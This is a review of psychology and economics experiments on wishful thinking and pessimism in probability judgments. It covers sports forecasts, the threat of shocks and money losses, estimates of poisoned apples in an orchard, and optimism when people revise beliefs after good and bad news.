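The analysis included 708 people with a favorite Major League Baseball team. Each saw basic facts about eight games, one of which involved their favorite, such as the teams' records and starting pitchers. Some people said which team they wanted to win before making a forecast, and others said so afterward. For the forecast, they named the team they believed would win, regardless of their wishes, and rated their confidence from 50 to 100. The bias was the difference between the likelihood they gave their favorite and the average estimate from four statistical models.

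Halfway through, some participants tried to explain a puzzle about why people today reject the prejudices of a century ago, although people have not changed in any basic way. Struggling with the apparent contradiction was supposed to strengthen their desire for consistency, and an unrelated reading task then kept them from resolving it. Other participants answered an easier version without the contradiction. The average bias toward the favorite team, in percentage points, was:

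| | Asked first whom they wanted to win | Asked first who would win |
|---|---|---|
| No puzzle before the game | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| Puzzle before the game | 18.6 | 6.2 |

The proposed explanation is that people who want to be consistent match their forecast to whatever they have just been thinking about. They move it toward a preference they have just stated, but when the forecast comes first, they have just read about the records and pitchers, so they follow those facts more closely. Each puzzle group had fewer than 90 people, and the drop to 6.2 is better supported than the increase from about 15 to 18.6, which was significant only by a one-sided test. Without the puzzle, the order made no difference to the bias, so asking for the forecast first is unlikely to reduce it on its own.

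Some of the 15-point bias came from the particular teams. In a game between the New York Yankees and the Texas Rangers, Yankees fans without the puzzle were 24 points too optimistic, while Rangers fans were 8 points too pessimistic. Both groups apparently overrated the Yankees. The effects of the puzzle remained after an adjustment that compared fans' forecasts with those expected from a neutral person for the same game.

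The confidence scale also turns biased picks into biased probabilities. Park and colleagues explain that researchers who use a scale starting at 50 assume that anyone who gave their pick a lower chance would have picked the other team. A fan who thinks her team has a 45 percent chance but picks it on a hunch cannot report 45. Suppose that 80 percent of fans pick their own team in an even game, and that everyone reports 75 percent confidence in their pick. The average probability they give their own team is then 65 percent, which is 15 points too high, even if desire affected only which team they picked.

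## The threat of electric shocks and financial losses

Besides hoping for pleasant things, as football fans do, people hope to avoid unpleasant ones. A patient waiting for a test result, for example, would feel calmer if she thought the disease unlikely. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, studied such wishes in five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants tried to identify patterns on a screen, knowing that one of the two possible patterns could bring them an electric shock or cost them money.

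### Why mistakes can reveal a wish

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam received mild electric shocks through one wrist. The researchers adjusted the current until each person had rated the shock 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain three times in a row. Participants then saw a striped patch on a screen for 0.15 seconds and said whether it was tilted to the left or the right. They did this 216 times.

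Participants knew in advance which tilt was dangerous. If the patch had that tilt, they faced a one in three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds; otherwise, no shock came. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and accurate answers earned them more money, so they had good reason to report what they saw. The researchers also varied which tilt was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" could not affect the result.

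Suppose a participant would identify either pattern correctly 70 percent of the time if she had no bias. If hoping to avoid a shock biases her, she will mistake the dangerous pattern for the harmless one more often, and her accuracy on dangerous patterns might fall to 65 percent. When the harmless pattern appears, the same bias favors the correct answer, and her accuracy might rise to 75 percent. Engelmann and colleagues measure wishful thinking by this gap, which is 10 points here. The gap would be 100 points for someone who always gave the harmless answer and −100 for someone who always gave the dangerous one.

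The later experiments took place online and replaced the shocks with the threat of losing money. In the second, participants started a round with £25 and could lose £5 at a time, and each loss came with an animation of an exploding bag of money.

| Experiment | People | What they had to identify | What they stood to lose | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | the tilt of one patch | an electric shock | 4.1 points |
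| 2 | 221 | the tilt of one patch | 10 pence or £5 | 16.5 points |
| 3 | 426 | the general tilt of eight patches | £1 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 407 | whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | £1 | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 600 | the tilt of one patch | 50 pence, described as a loss or as a missed gain | about 14 points for losses, −5 for gains |

Over the first four experiments, participants identified 78.1 percent of harmless patterns correctly and 69.8 percent of threatening ones. Those percentages imply an odds ratio of about 1.5, compared with the average of 2.26 for predictions in games of chance. In the second experiment, the odds ratio was close to that average, at about 2.2, when participants were paid most for accuracy. Engelmann and colleagues do not know why the effects differ so much in size, and they warn against using them to predict the bias in other settings.

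The second and fourth experiments included rounds in which nobody could lose anything, to check whether seeing a threatening pattern frightened people and distracted them from recognizing it. Accuracy in those rounds was between accuracy for threatening patterns and accuracy for harmless ones. In the second experiment, with the larger accuracy prize, it was 60 percent for threatening patterns, 71 percent when there was no threat and about 77 percent for harmless patterns. Distraction does not explain why people did better on harmless patterns than in rounds with no threat.

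Most participants also did not believe that their answers controlled the losses. When asked what had caused the losses, 81 percent chose the correct explanation. Their average gap was 8.3 points, compared with 9.7 points among the rest, and the difference was not significant.

The averages hide stable differences between people. Participants with a large gap in one half of the trials tended to have one in the other half too, with a correlation of around 0.5. Most leaned toward the harmless answer, but some leaned toward the threatening one.

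### Why unclear evidence matters

The gap was larger for harder patterns in each of the first four experiments. With electric shocks, it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest, but only the gap for the hardest patterns was statistically significant. In the second experiment, the gap was about 9 points larger for harder patterns.

Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to deceive themselves when the evidence is weak. But the gap would grow even if people always leaned toward the harmless answer by the same amount, because a slight lean changes an answer only when the evidence is nearly balanced. If errors in perception follow a bell curve, a lean that produces a gap of about 6 points when people are right 80 percent of the time will produce a gap of about 8 points when they are right 60 percent of the time. A constant lean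 could therefore explain part of the increase, but probably not a rise from 2.5 points to 8. Under either explanation, wishes affect answers most when the evidence is least clear.

### A model of hope and its costs

Engelmann and colleagues designed their experiments around a theory, often used by economists, that people balance the comfort of a hopeful belief against the harm from being wrong. In a well-known version of the theory, *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Brunnermeier and Parker point out that a little optimism noticeably improves a person's mood and usually worsens her decisions only very slightly.

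In the model for the shock experiment, a participant first forms an honest belief about which pattern she saw, and then shifts it by some amount d toward the harmless pattern. The shift has three effects:

- It relieves her anxiety by σqZ × d. Here σ is how much the thought of a future shock troubles her, q is the chance of a shock if the dangerous pattern appeared, and Z is how bad the shock would be.
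- It lowers her expected winnings by M × d²/2, where M is the prize for accuracy.
- It takes a mental effort of λ × d², where λ is the difficulty of believing something other than what the evidence suggests. The model assumes that λ is higher when the evidence is clearer.

Doubling the shift doubles the relief but quadruples both costs, so a small shift is always worthwhile and a large one is not. The best shift is σqZ/(M + 2λ). It lowers her confidence in the correct answer when the dangerous pattern appears and raises it by the same amount when the harmless one appears. The total gap, W, is therefore twice as large:

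W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

For example, let σZ be 0.3, q be 1/3 and λ be 1. With an accuracy prize of 1, W is 0.2/3, or about 6.7 percentage points. A participant whose honest belief in the correct answer is 70 percent would report about 67 percent when that answer means danger and 73 percent when it means safety. Raising the prize to 20 should remove most of this bias, because W falls to 0.2/22, or about 0.9 points.

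### What larger prizes did

In the first experiment, the gap was about 1.4 points smaller with a prize of €20 than with a prize of €1, which was not a significant difference. In the second, the gap was 16.6 points with a prize of 10 pence and 17.0 points with a prize of £8. In the third, even raising the prize 200-fold, from 5 pence to £10, made no difference. Participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder when more was at stake, so they had noticed the money. But they could do little to improve their view of a patch that had already vanished, and their accuracy did not rise significantly.

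Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people do not weigh the financial cost when they deceive themselves, but the results also fit the original model if λ is large. Nobody has measured λ, and the example used a value of 1 only for convenience. If λ were 50, raising the prize from 1 to 20 would shrink the bias by 16 percent, which these experiments could easily have missed.

Participants also had little to gain by correcting the bias, even when the prize was large. Engelmann and colleagues estimate that the bias cost participants 87 pence in the second experiment when the prize was £8, but they count only threatening patterns. On harmless patterns, the same bias helped people give the correct answer. Across both kinds of pattern, accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower in rounds with possible losses than in rounds without them, which is worth about 22 pence on an £8 prize. In the fourth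 experiment, accuracy was almost the same in both kinds of round.

Even with a high λ, the model's other prediction, that W should rise in proportion to Z, does not fit the results. In the second experiment, the larger loss (£5) was fifty times the smaller one (10 pence), but it widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which was not significant. However, the larger loss may not have felt fifty times as bad. Average anxiety on a five-point scale was 4.15 for the larger loss and 3.39 for the smaller one.

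In the fourth experiment, people had up to 40 seconds to judge the dots, so they could earn the larger prize by counting them. Afterward, 9 percent said they had always counted, 38 percent said sometimes and 53 percent said never. Those who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed no significant bias. Among those who sometimes counted, the bias was significantly smaller when the prize was £10 than when it was 5 pence. Among those who never counted, the larger prize did not reduce the bias.

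This suggests that money reduces wishful thinking when it leads people to get better evidence. The support for this explanation is not very strong, because participants chose whether to count and the larger prize did not significantly reduce the bias in the whole group. But the explanation does fit the experiment in which most football fans stayed optimistic with $50 at stake, since trying harder would not have told them who would win.

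Engelmann and colleagues therefore propose a revised model in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit but not beyond it. Clearer evidence lowers the limit, but a larger prize has no effect unless it prompts people to look more carefully.

### How far did probabilities move?

These gaps in accuracy are for choices between two answers. Only participants in the first experiment also gave a probability. After each answer, they stated how confident they were that it was correct, from 50 to 100 percent. The computer then drew a random number in the same range. If the number was higher than their stated confidence, they entered a lottery with the random number as their percentage chance of winning the prize. Otherwise they won the prize if their answer was correct. Someone who overstates her confidence may miss a lottery with better odds than her own answer, so she does best by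 being honest.

Engelmann and colleagues used the answers and confidence ratings to calculate how likely participants thought it was that they had seen the dangerous pattern. The average was 48.57 percent, compared with a true figure of 50. The difference was statistically significant but small. Since the dangerous pattern led to a shock a third of the time, this average implies that people put the chance of a shock at about 16.2 percent instead of 16.7.

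The shift in choices was also small in this experiment, with participants saying they had seen the dangerous pattern about 48 percent of the time, so desire affected their probabilities nearly as much as their choices. This is evidence against the view that wishes affect only guesses. But the two measures are not independent, because a confidence scale that starts at 50, like the one in the baseball experiment, turns some of the bias in choices into bias in probabilities.

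Engelmann and colleagues stopped asking participants how confident they were after the first experiment, partly to keep the online instructions short, so nobody knows how far probabilities moved in the second experiment, where choices shifted most. Many participants may have been nearly undecided about a patch they had barely seen. If so, a very small shift in belief, or a habit of giving the hopeful answer when unsure, could have produced the whole 17-point gap.

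### The same money described as a gain

The fifth experiment tested whether the threat of losing money has a special effect. Half of the 600 participants began with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared. The others began with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish the 32 trials with £8, so only the description of the payoffs differed.

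People in the loss group reported more anxiety and less excitement, and they were about 14 points more accurate on harmless patterns than on threatening ones. The bias reversed in the gain group, where participants were about 5 points less accurate when the pattern would earn them money than when it would not.

Hedging is one possible reason for the reversal. A participant who answered that no gain was coming had a chance of winning the accuracy prize if she missed the 50 pence. In support of this, Engelmann and colleagues found that the reversal was small and not significant among people who described themselves as willing to take risks. But the accuracy prize was £1 for one randomly chosen trial, so each answer was worth only about 3 pence on average, which is very little insurance against missing 50 pence. The loss group could hedge in the same way, although Engelmann and colleagues suggest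 that people in that group may not have noticed.

In both groups, people avoided reporting the pattern that changed their earnings. A simpler possible explanation is that they treated the task as watching for that pattern and answered "no" unless they were fairly sure they had seen it. This reluctance would look like optimism when the pattern meant a loss and like pessimism when it meant a gain. A reluctance worth 9.5 points, combined with a wishful bias of 4.5 points in both groups, would produce gaps of 14 and −5. Reluctance could also have inflated the gaps in the first four experiments, where the pattern to watch for was always the threatening one. It would also explain why the size of the loss mattered so little.

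Some of the evidence supports anxiety as the explanation instead. In the second and fourth experiments, people who reported more anxiety showed somewhat more wishful thinking, though the link did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the fifth, among people who reported strong emotions, the bias remained strong for losses and the reversal for gains shrank. But the researchers did not assign these emotions at random, so people who felt them may have differed in other ways too.

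### Farmers, bakers and the price of wheat

If losses are special, that might explain why economists who offered people gains have reported such different results. Mayraz found wishful thinking in an experiment with 145 Oxford students, who were shown price charts and told they were for wheat. "Farmers" would sell wheat and earn more if the price was high, while "bakers" would buy it and earn more if the price was low. Prices could range from £4,000 to £16,000, and the students received £1 or 50 pence in real money for each £1,000 of profit. On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did. The gap was £635 for the charts that left students least certain and £269 for the others.

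Mayraz left out 13 students who admitted deliberately reporting a higher or lower price than they expected. With them included, the gap was £390, as one would expect if some of them were hedging.

The experiment also tested *Optimal Expectations* directly. In Mayraz's version of that theory, which includes no mental cost, the bias should be inversely proportional to the accuracy bonus. Raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 should therefore have cut the gap to a fifth. Instead, the gap was £298 with a bonus of £1, £569 with £2 and £645 with £5. The increase could easily be due to chance, but the results were inconsistent with the predicted fall.

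Mayraz prefers a theory in which desire affects beliefs directly, regardless of the cost of being wrong. In this theory, people multiply the odds of an outcome by a factor that depends on how much they want it and how optimistic they are. If the factor is 1.2, even odds become 1.2 to 1, or about 55 percent, whether people can earn £1 or £5 for accuracy.

In *Farmers and Bakers*, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) tried to replicate the result with 181 people online and found the opposite. Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than farmers did. Compared with a neutral group that had no role, farmers predicted prices $238 lower and bakers $189 higher, so both expected prices that would hurt them. Among farmers, only those willing to take risks predicted higher prices than the neutral group.

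Among other changes, the replication may not have paid participants their profits, which could be crucial. Huseynov and colleagues describe a $10 reward for an accurate prediction and a flat fee of $8, but no payment that depended on the price. If the profits were imaginary, participants had little reason to want any particular price, and the experiment was a poor test of wishful thinking. That would explain their lack of optimism, but not their pessimism. If the profits were real, hedging could explain the pessimism and why people willing to take risks didn't show it.

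Huseynov and colleagues also asked cattle producers, acting as buyers or sellers, to predict the market prices of bulls from videos. The producers were optimistic, but the bias disappeared once they received more data about the animals. This agrees with the other evidence that people are less wishful when they have clearer information.

*Wishful betting* (Lahav and Santo, 2022) reports a third wheat experiment, in which participants profited from either buying or selling. They bet more on the prices they wanted but did not think those prices were more likely.

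*Testing models of belief bias* (Coutts, 2019) is harder to classify. Beliefs were too optimistic overall, but Engelmann and colleagues count wishful thinking in only one of the three tasks. Larger payments for accuracy made people report higher probabilities, often further from the truth. In a 2015 draft, Coutts presented this as support for the theory that mental effort, rather than money, limits self-deception, but in the published version he concluded that such theories do not explain how beliefs respond to financial incentives. Engelmann and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Barron, who found that people gave equal weight to good and bad news about their chances of winning money.

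### Do losses explain the conflict?

Engelmann and colleagues argue that the results are mixed because earlier laboratory studies dealt almost entirely with gains, which cause less anxiety. Their fifth experiment supports this, because changing only the description of the money reversed the bias. The argument also fits the findings of Huseynov and colleagues, Lahav and Santo, and Barron, who all found no wishful thinking about gains.

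It does not fit Mayraz's experiment, where students could only gain and were still biased. It fits the older psychology experiments even less well, because many of them included losses. Bar-Hillel and Budescu's participants lost money if certain colors came up, and they did not judge those colors less likely. When Windschitl and colleagues asked students for their hunches, the students were optimistic about winning cards but not about losing ones, the reverse of what Engelmann and colleagues found.

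The losses in those experiments may have been too mild to frighten anyone. A participant who might lose a dollar on a card probably feels less anxious than one who watches £25 shrink by £5 at a time. But a loss of 10 pence produced a large bias in the second experiment, so the amount of money alone cannot explain the difference.

The type of answer people gave explains some of the conflicting results that losses do not explain. Lahav and Santo's participants showed a bias in their bets but not in their beliefs, and card players show one in their predictions but hardly any in their probabilities. Most of the evidence from Engelmann and colleagues also consists of choices. But the type of answer does not explain the gain group's results either. People in that group made choices and leaned away from the answer they wanted, whereas card players readily predict a card that would win them money.

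The idea that anxiety makes people hopeful also conflicts with another group of experiments, in which people judged an event more likely because it would be worse.

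## When worse outcomes are judged more likely

Psychologists call the tendency to judge worse outcomes more likely the severity effect. It is hard to detect in everyday judgments because grave events also tend to be rarer than mild ones. For example, radiographers have overestimated the chance that a lesion was a malignant tumor, and weather forecasters have overestimated the chance of severe weather. But Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, points out that both are uncommon, and that people tend to overestimate how often uncommon events happen, whether or not they are severe.

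### Deadly apples and sour ones

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem by showing everyone the same pictures and changing only the story that went with them. Each picture was a grid of 2,236 yellow and gray cells, and each cell represented an apple tree in a farmer's orchard. Yellow cells made up less than 5 percent of one grid, 50 percent of another and more than 90 percent of the third. Some participants read that apples from the yellow trees were fatally poisonous, and others read that they tasted sour. For each grid, everyone estimated the chance that the farmer's young daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose a tree at random.

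Participants gave higher estimates when the apples were deadly. Harris's doctoral thesis describes this experiment and five others that compared a grave outcome with a mild one. The gaps below are approximate, calculated from the published test statistics:

| Scene | Grave outcome | Mild outcome | People | Extra probability given to the grave outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | a deadly apple | a sour apple | 73 | 5 points |
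| Orchard, repeated | a deadly apple | a sour apple | 100 | 3 points |
| Orchard, new colors and wording | a deadly apple | a sour apple | 227 | 3 points |
| Bomb dropped near a river | it destroys a city | it explodes in empty fields | 61 | no significant difference |
| The same, with a grid drawn over the map | it destroys a city | it explodes in empty fields | 110 | no significant difference |
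| Debris falling from training aircraft | it kills people in a town | it litters a wasteland | 205 | 2.5 points |

In the first two experiments, only the story about deadly apples mentioned how worried the farmer was. In the third, the farmer was just as worried about sour apples, and the gap in estimates remained. When less than 5 percent of the trees were bad, people who read about sour apples put the chance at 13 percent on average, and people who read about deadly apples put it even higher. So the gap wasn't simply due to people looking at the grid more carefully when the apples were deadly, since that should have made their estimates more accurate.

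The effect is small, though, and three of the four positive results had p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, so slightly different data would have made them nonsignificant. Some further support comes from five experiments on optimism about personal risks, which Harris and colleagues published in 2017. After removing some statistical distortions, they found no optimism, but two of the experiments showed a severity effect.

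### Why caution might raise an estimate

The bomb story produced no severity effect, and Harris suspected that this was because nobody in it could act on an estimate. The plane was running out of fuel, and the bomb was going to fall regardless. In the orchard story, the farmer could still keep his daughter away from the trees, so an estimate that was too low might lead to her death.

Harris attributes the severity effect to asymmetric loss, meaning that an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other. In his example, a woman's colleague is in the hospital with meningitis. If the woman underestimates her own risk, she may ignore the first symptoms and get treatment too late. If she overestimates it, she worries needlessly and perhaps has an unnecessary checkup. If the colleague had only a cold, neither error would matter much.

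Suppose her best guess is a 10 percent chance of infection, but she thinks the true figure could equally well be 5, 10 or 15 percent. If each point of error does the same harm in either direction, she does best to say 10. Now suppose each point too low does four units of harm and each point too high does one. Saying 10 percent then does 8.3 units of harm on average, because it does 5 units if the truth is 5 percent, none if it is 10 and 20 if it is 15. Saying 15 percent does only 5 units on average, so it is the cautious answer even though her best guess is still 10.

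Harris regards this shading as a rational response to being unsure of one's own estimate, but it can distort a later decision. In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be. If she has already raised the probability of meningitis because it is dangerous, she counts the danger twice.

To test the explanation, Harris and his coauthors told 192 people about the deadly apples and varied what the farmer could do. Some read that he had no feasible way left to protect his daughter. Others read that he was considering an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting her, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. Estimates were about 3 points higher among those who read about the fence.

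Both groups read about the same poison, so fear of the poison does not explain the difference. In a 2001 experiment by Lerner and Keltner, fear made people more pessimistic about the future, but Harris argues that fear is usually strongest when people have no control, which would have raised estimates in the other group. However, the fence story changed more than the farmer's control, because it also added a second danger to the child and made the participant an adviser.

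The experiment on falling debris varied both severity and control. Participants' estimates were about 4 points higher for the deadly outcome than for the harmless one when the air force was still considering where to train, and about 1 point higher when it had no other airspace. That fits the explanation, but the difference between the two gaps was not significant. Harris also tested for the exact pattern he had predicted, and that result was significant. However, this test compares the version with avoidable deaths to the other three versions combined, so it could also be significant if severity and control each raised estimates separately.

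The two bomb experiments are also weak evidence, because they had too few participants to reliably detect a 3-point gap. The severity effect probably depends on control, but these experiments do not firmly establish that.

### Arousal and imagination

Vosgerau's idea is that people with a stake in an outcome mistake their arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely, which would explain pessimism as well as optimism. A football fan might take her racing heart before a match as a sign that her team will win, and a patient waiting for test results might take his as a sign that he is ill.

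In the first of his four studies, arousal raised people's likelihood judgments. In the second, he traced the increase to people misreading the arousal from their stake in an outcome as a sign that it was more likely. In the last, he found both optimism and pessimism among soccer fans outside the laboratory.

The explanation has not held up well. De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, repeated Vosgerau's procedures and tested his idea in new ways, but could not reproduce the effect. A Bayesian meta-analysis of their results, which compared how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, favored no effect. This is stronger evidence against the idea than a nonsignificant result would be. Harris had proposed the rival explanation based on caution, so a replication by an independent laboratory would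 still be useful.

People may also judge losses more likely because losses are easier to picture. Five experiments in *Losses loom more likely than gains* (Bilgin, 2012) suggest that losses attract attention, that people then imagine them, and that imagining them makes them seem more probable. Suppose someone refuses a coin toss that would win or lose her $100. Economists usually explain such refusals by loss aversion: losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. Bilgin's results suggest that she may also feel that the losing side is more likely to come up. Unlike asymmetric loss, this explanation applies even when she has no control over the outcome.

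The older experiments with games of chance, though, don't suggest that losses generally seem more likely than gains. Bar-Hillel and Budescu's participants sometimes gave higher probabilities to colors that would cost them money, but across all the games of chance in the 2007 meta-analysis, likelihood judgments were on average neither optimistic nor pessimistic. This may be because people rely little on imagination when they can see or count the cards.

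In Pruitt and Hoge's experiment with flashing lights, by contrast, participants rated the next flash more probable the more it was worth to them, from a loss of 50 cents to a gain of 50 cents. Harris suspects that participants did not expect a psychologist to take their money. If so, they had a sensible reason to think that flashes with a reward would be more common than those with a penalty, and their answers need not reflect wishful thinking.

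### Bracing for bad news

People may also lower their forecasts to brace for disappointment (defensive pessimism) or to avoid tempting fate. Park and colleagues list Risen and Gilovich's work on tempting fate among studies suggesting that forecasts can be too gloomy for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

Timing can matter, as Taylor and Shepperd showed in an experiment published in 1998. They led people to believe they were being tested for a medical condition, which had serious consequences in one version and minor ones in another. Optimism disappeared among people who expected the result of the serious test at any moment. Among those who did not expect to hear a result, severity made no difference. Harris attributes the loss of optimism to a fear of jinxing the result, but people bracing for disappointment would have answered the same way.

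Wanting to avoid a disaster can therefore raise or lower someone's estimate of its probability, so the direction of any bias in estimates of AI catastrophe is not obvious in advance.

### A changed belief or a changed number?

People who give a higher estimate for a worse outcome may believe it is more likely, or they may overstate their belief because that seems wiser. Harris leans toward the first explanation but accepts that the question is hard to settle. Some participants contacted the researchers afterward with questions, and they asked only how accurate they had been, which suggests that they had not knowingly exaggerated.

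He also cites a 1999 experiment by Bottom and Paese in which pairs of people bargained over a used truck. Buyers were told to pay less than $15,500 and sellers to get more than $13,500, and each guessed the other's limit. The guesses were too optimistic, even though the opponent would never see them. When the other side revealed its real limit, some people kept believing their own guess and concluded that their opponent was lying.

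This evidence is thin. People who write to a researcher may not be typical, and the bargainers made hopeful guesses rather than gloomy ones. The fence story also gives participants an obvious reason to exaggerate, since the farmer will act on their answer. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent might say 15 to make sure the farmer takes it seriously.

Professional forecasters seem to do something similar even when they already know the probability. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, ran two studies with 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia. The forecasters read the numerical probability that a weather event would have a certain impact, then issued a warning by clicking on a chart with four rows for likelihood, from very low to high, and four columns for severity. In the main study, they chose higher likelihood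 rows for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same probability.

The pattern varied by country. In the main study, 79 percent of forecasters in Vietnam and 61 percent in Indonesia gave higher likelihood ratings overall to the severe impacts, compared with 52 percent in Malaysia and 47 percent in the Philippines. The average difference was significant only in Vietnam and Indonesia. An earlier pilot study found the effect in the Philippines but not in Indonesia, so the differences between countries may not be stable. Experience with this kind of forecasting did not reduce the effect.

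The forecasters were given the number, so the effect probably came from how they translated it into a warning rather than from a mistaken belief about the weather. They also didn't need the likelihood rows to signal danger, because the columns already did that. Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that people who issue warnings exaggerate likelihoods because the public may not appreciate how serious a situation is. But the forecasters may have felt that "medium" fits a 30 percent chance of deaths better than a 30 percent chance of wet streets.

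An experiment could separate what people believe from what they report by varying who sees their estimates. Participants would judge the same orchard, with either deadly or sour apples, and be paid under a rule that rewards accurate, honest estimates. Half would answer in private, and half would be told that their estimate would go to someone deciding on a precaution. If the deadly apples raised only the estimates that someone else would act on, people would be adjusting their reports. If private estimates rose too, people's beliefs would probably have changed.

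### Optimism about shocks, pessimism about apples

In the experiments with electric shocks and financial losses, people leaned toward thinking they were safe. They faced a real threat and could do nothing about it, so a hopeful belief could comfort them without making them careless. In the orchard story, the child is fictional, so believing she is safe brings little comfort. The farmer can also act to prevent the poisoning, and underestimating the danger might stop him from doing so.

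Control alone cannot explain the opposite results. Taking it away should remove the reason for pessimism without giving people a reason for optimism, and the bomb story produced neither. People may also need a personal stake before they deceive themselves. Harris partly tested this in four further experiments, which used similar displays but paired good outcomes with stories increasingly relevant to the participants. Their estimates did not rise. He had expected this because he thinks misjudging the chance of something good does no harm comparable to overlooking a danger. That is debatable, since a person who underestimates her chances may pass up an opportunity.

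How people answered may also matter. The shock and loss experiments mostly asked people to choose between two patterns, so a reluctance to report the threatening one could have looked like optimism. In the orchard experiment, both groups estimated the same thing, the percentage of yellow cells, so a similar reluctance would have lowered both groups' estimates and left the gap between them unchanged. The probabilities of danger in the shock experiment were only 1.4 points too low, while the orchard stories moved estimates 3 to 5 points the other way. But the orchard participants earned nothing for accuracy and had less reason to resist shading their answers.

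Researchers could test the role of control by letting participants in the shock experiment pay a small sum to switch off the current after judging each pattern. A mistaken judgment of "safe" would then expose them to a shock they could have avoided. If caution causes the severity effect, their optimism should shrink or turn into pessimism. If they stayed just as optimistic, the difference between the two sets of experiments would have to come from something else, such as the real threat to the participants themselves.

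## Good news, bad news and revised probabilities

In most of the experiments described so far, people made only one forecast. Outside the laboratory, people revise their forecasts as they learn more, and their wishes could affect how much they revise. Someone who accepts welcome facts more readily than unwelcome ones will become too hopeful over time, even if her first estimate was unbiased.

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, tested this with what is now called the belief update task. Nineteen people lay in a brain scanner and considered 80 misfortunes, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease. They estimated their own chance of experiencing each one, then saw the average rate among people in similar circumstances. Later they estimated their chance of each misfortune again.

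Suppose the average chance of cancer is 30 percent. That is good news for someone who had estimated her own chance at 40 percent and bad news for someone who had estimated 10 percent. In the paper's illustration, the first person's estimate falls to 31 percent, while the second person's rises only to 14 percent.

Fifteen of the 19 participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Sharot and colleagues also measured how much people's revisions increased with the size of their original errors. The average slope was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news, so an extra 10 points of error went with about 7 extra points of revision after good news and about 3 after bad. All 19 participants had a steeper slope for good news. They remembered both kinds of news equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

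These are stated probabilities, which desire barely affected in the card experiments. A lasting difference of this size would also matter a good deal. Suppose someone hears alternately that a risk is 20 percent and that it is 40 percent, and each time moves 72 percent of the way toward the lower figure but only 33 percent of the way toward the higher one. Her estimate would end up swinging between about 22 and 28 percent, always below the midpoint of 30.

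### How a rational person can show the same pattern

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the task can make a perfectly rational person look optimistic. Harris, who ran the orchard experiments, had made a similar case in *Autism, optimism and positive events* (2013). Garrett and Sharot (2017), two opponents of the 2016 argument, set it out in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*.

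The argument relies on Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Under this rule, a person multiplies her starting odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favors one possibility over the other. In this task, she can start from the odds for an average member of the population and multiply them by a ratio that reflects what she knows about herself. If she has no family history of a disease, for example, the ratio might be 0.5, which halves her odds.

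Now suppose she learns that the average risk is 30 percent. The table shows how far she should move if she had previously thought the average was 20 points higher or 20 points lower than that:

| Average risk, as she believed | Her own risk before | Her own risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 17.6% | down 15.7 points |
| 10% | 5.3% | 17.6% | up 12.4 points |

In both cases she was equally wrong about the average and followed Bayes's rule, yet the good news changed her estimate more, because equal steps in percentage points are not equal steps in odds. With a ratio of 1, her estimate would move 20 points either way. With a ratio of 2, meaning she thinks she is more at risk than average, bad news would move it 28 points and good news only 20.5.

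The usual way of measuring errors exaggerates the asymmetry. Sharot and colleagues compared people's estimates of their own risk with the true average, because they had not asked what people thought the average was. By that measure, the estimate of the woman in the table was 3.3 points too high before the good news and 24.7 points too low before the bad news. Her estimate would seem to have moved by nearly five times her error after the good news and by half her error after the bad news.

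The task can also misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a man thinks the average chance of being robbed is 40 percent but puts his own at 10 percent, and then learns that the average is 30 percent. Robbery is less common than he thought, so Bayes's rule lowers his own estimate to 6.7 percent. But because 30 percent is higher than his original 10 percent, the information is classified as bad news, and his sensible reduction looks like a failure to learn from bad news.

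### The defense of the task

Garrett and Sharot reply that this misclassification is rare and makes no practical difference. In two studies that also asked people to estimate the average, the asymmetry remained when the researchers classified the news by those estimates. But in a later study of their own, misclassification affected a quarter of the trials they analyzed, so it may not always be rare. Correct classification also does not change the asymmetry in the table, because both pieces of news there are already classified correctly.

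Garrett and Sharot reply that real participants do not have the ratios that the example in the table requires. Shah and colleagues had simulated 52 rational people, 93 percent of whom had ratios below 1. In Garrett and Sharot's data the average ratio was 1.12, not significantly different from 1, and another research group had found an average of 1.55. Rational people with such ratios should respond about equally to good and bad news, or more to bad news.

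Garrett and Sharot also calculated how far each of 32 participants should have moved under Bayes's rule. People fell further short of that change after bad news than after good. This is the most direct reply to the objection, but *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reports widespread "conservatism", meaning that people generally revise their beliefs too little. Someone who always moves 60 percent as far as she should will fall 8 points short when the right change is 20 points and 4 points short when it is 10. The larger shortfall after bad news could therefore mean only that bad news called for larger changes. But conservatism alone would not explain why people moved further after good news, so the result still partly answers the objection.

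### Good events and a lopsided scale

Researchers can also test for wishful thinking by asking about pleasant events. If people favor good news, they should revise their estimates more when they learn that a pleasant event is more likely than they thought. Shah and colleagues found that participants instead revised more when the true rate was lower than expected, whether the event was pleasant or unpleasant. This suggests that the pattern comes from a flaw in the task rather than from wishful thinking.

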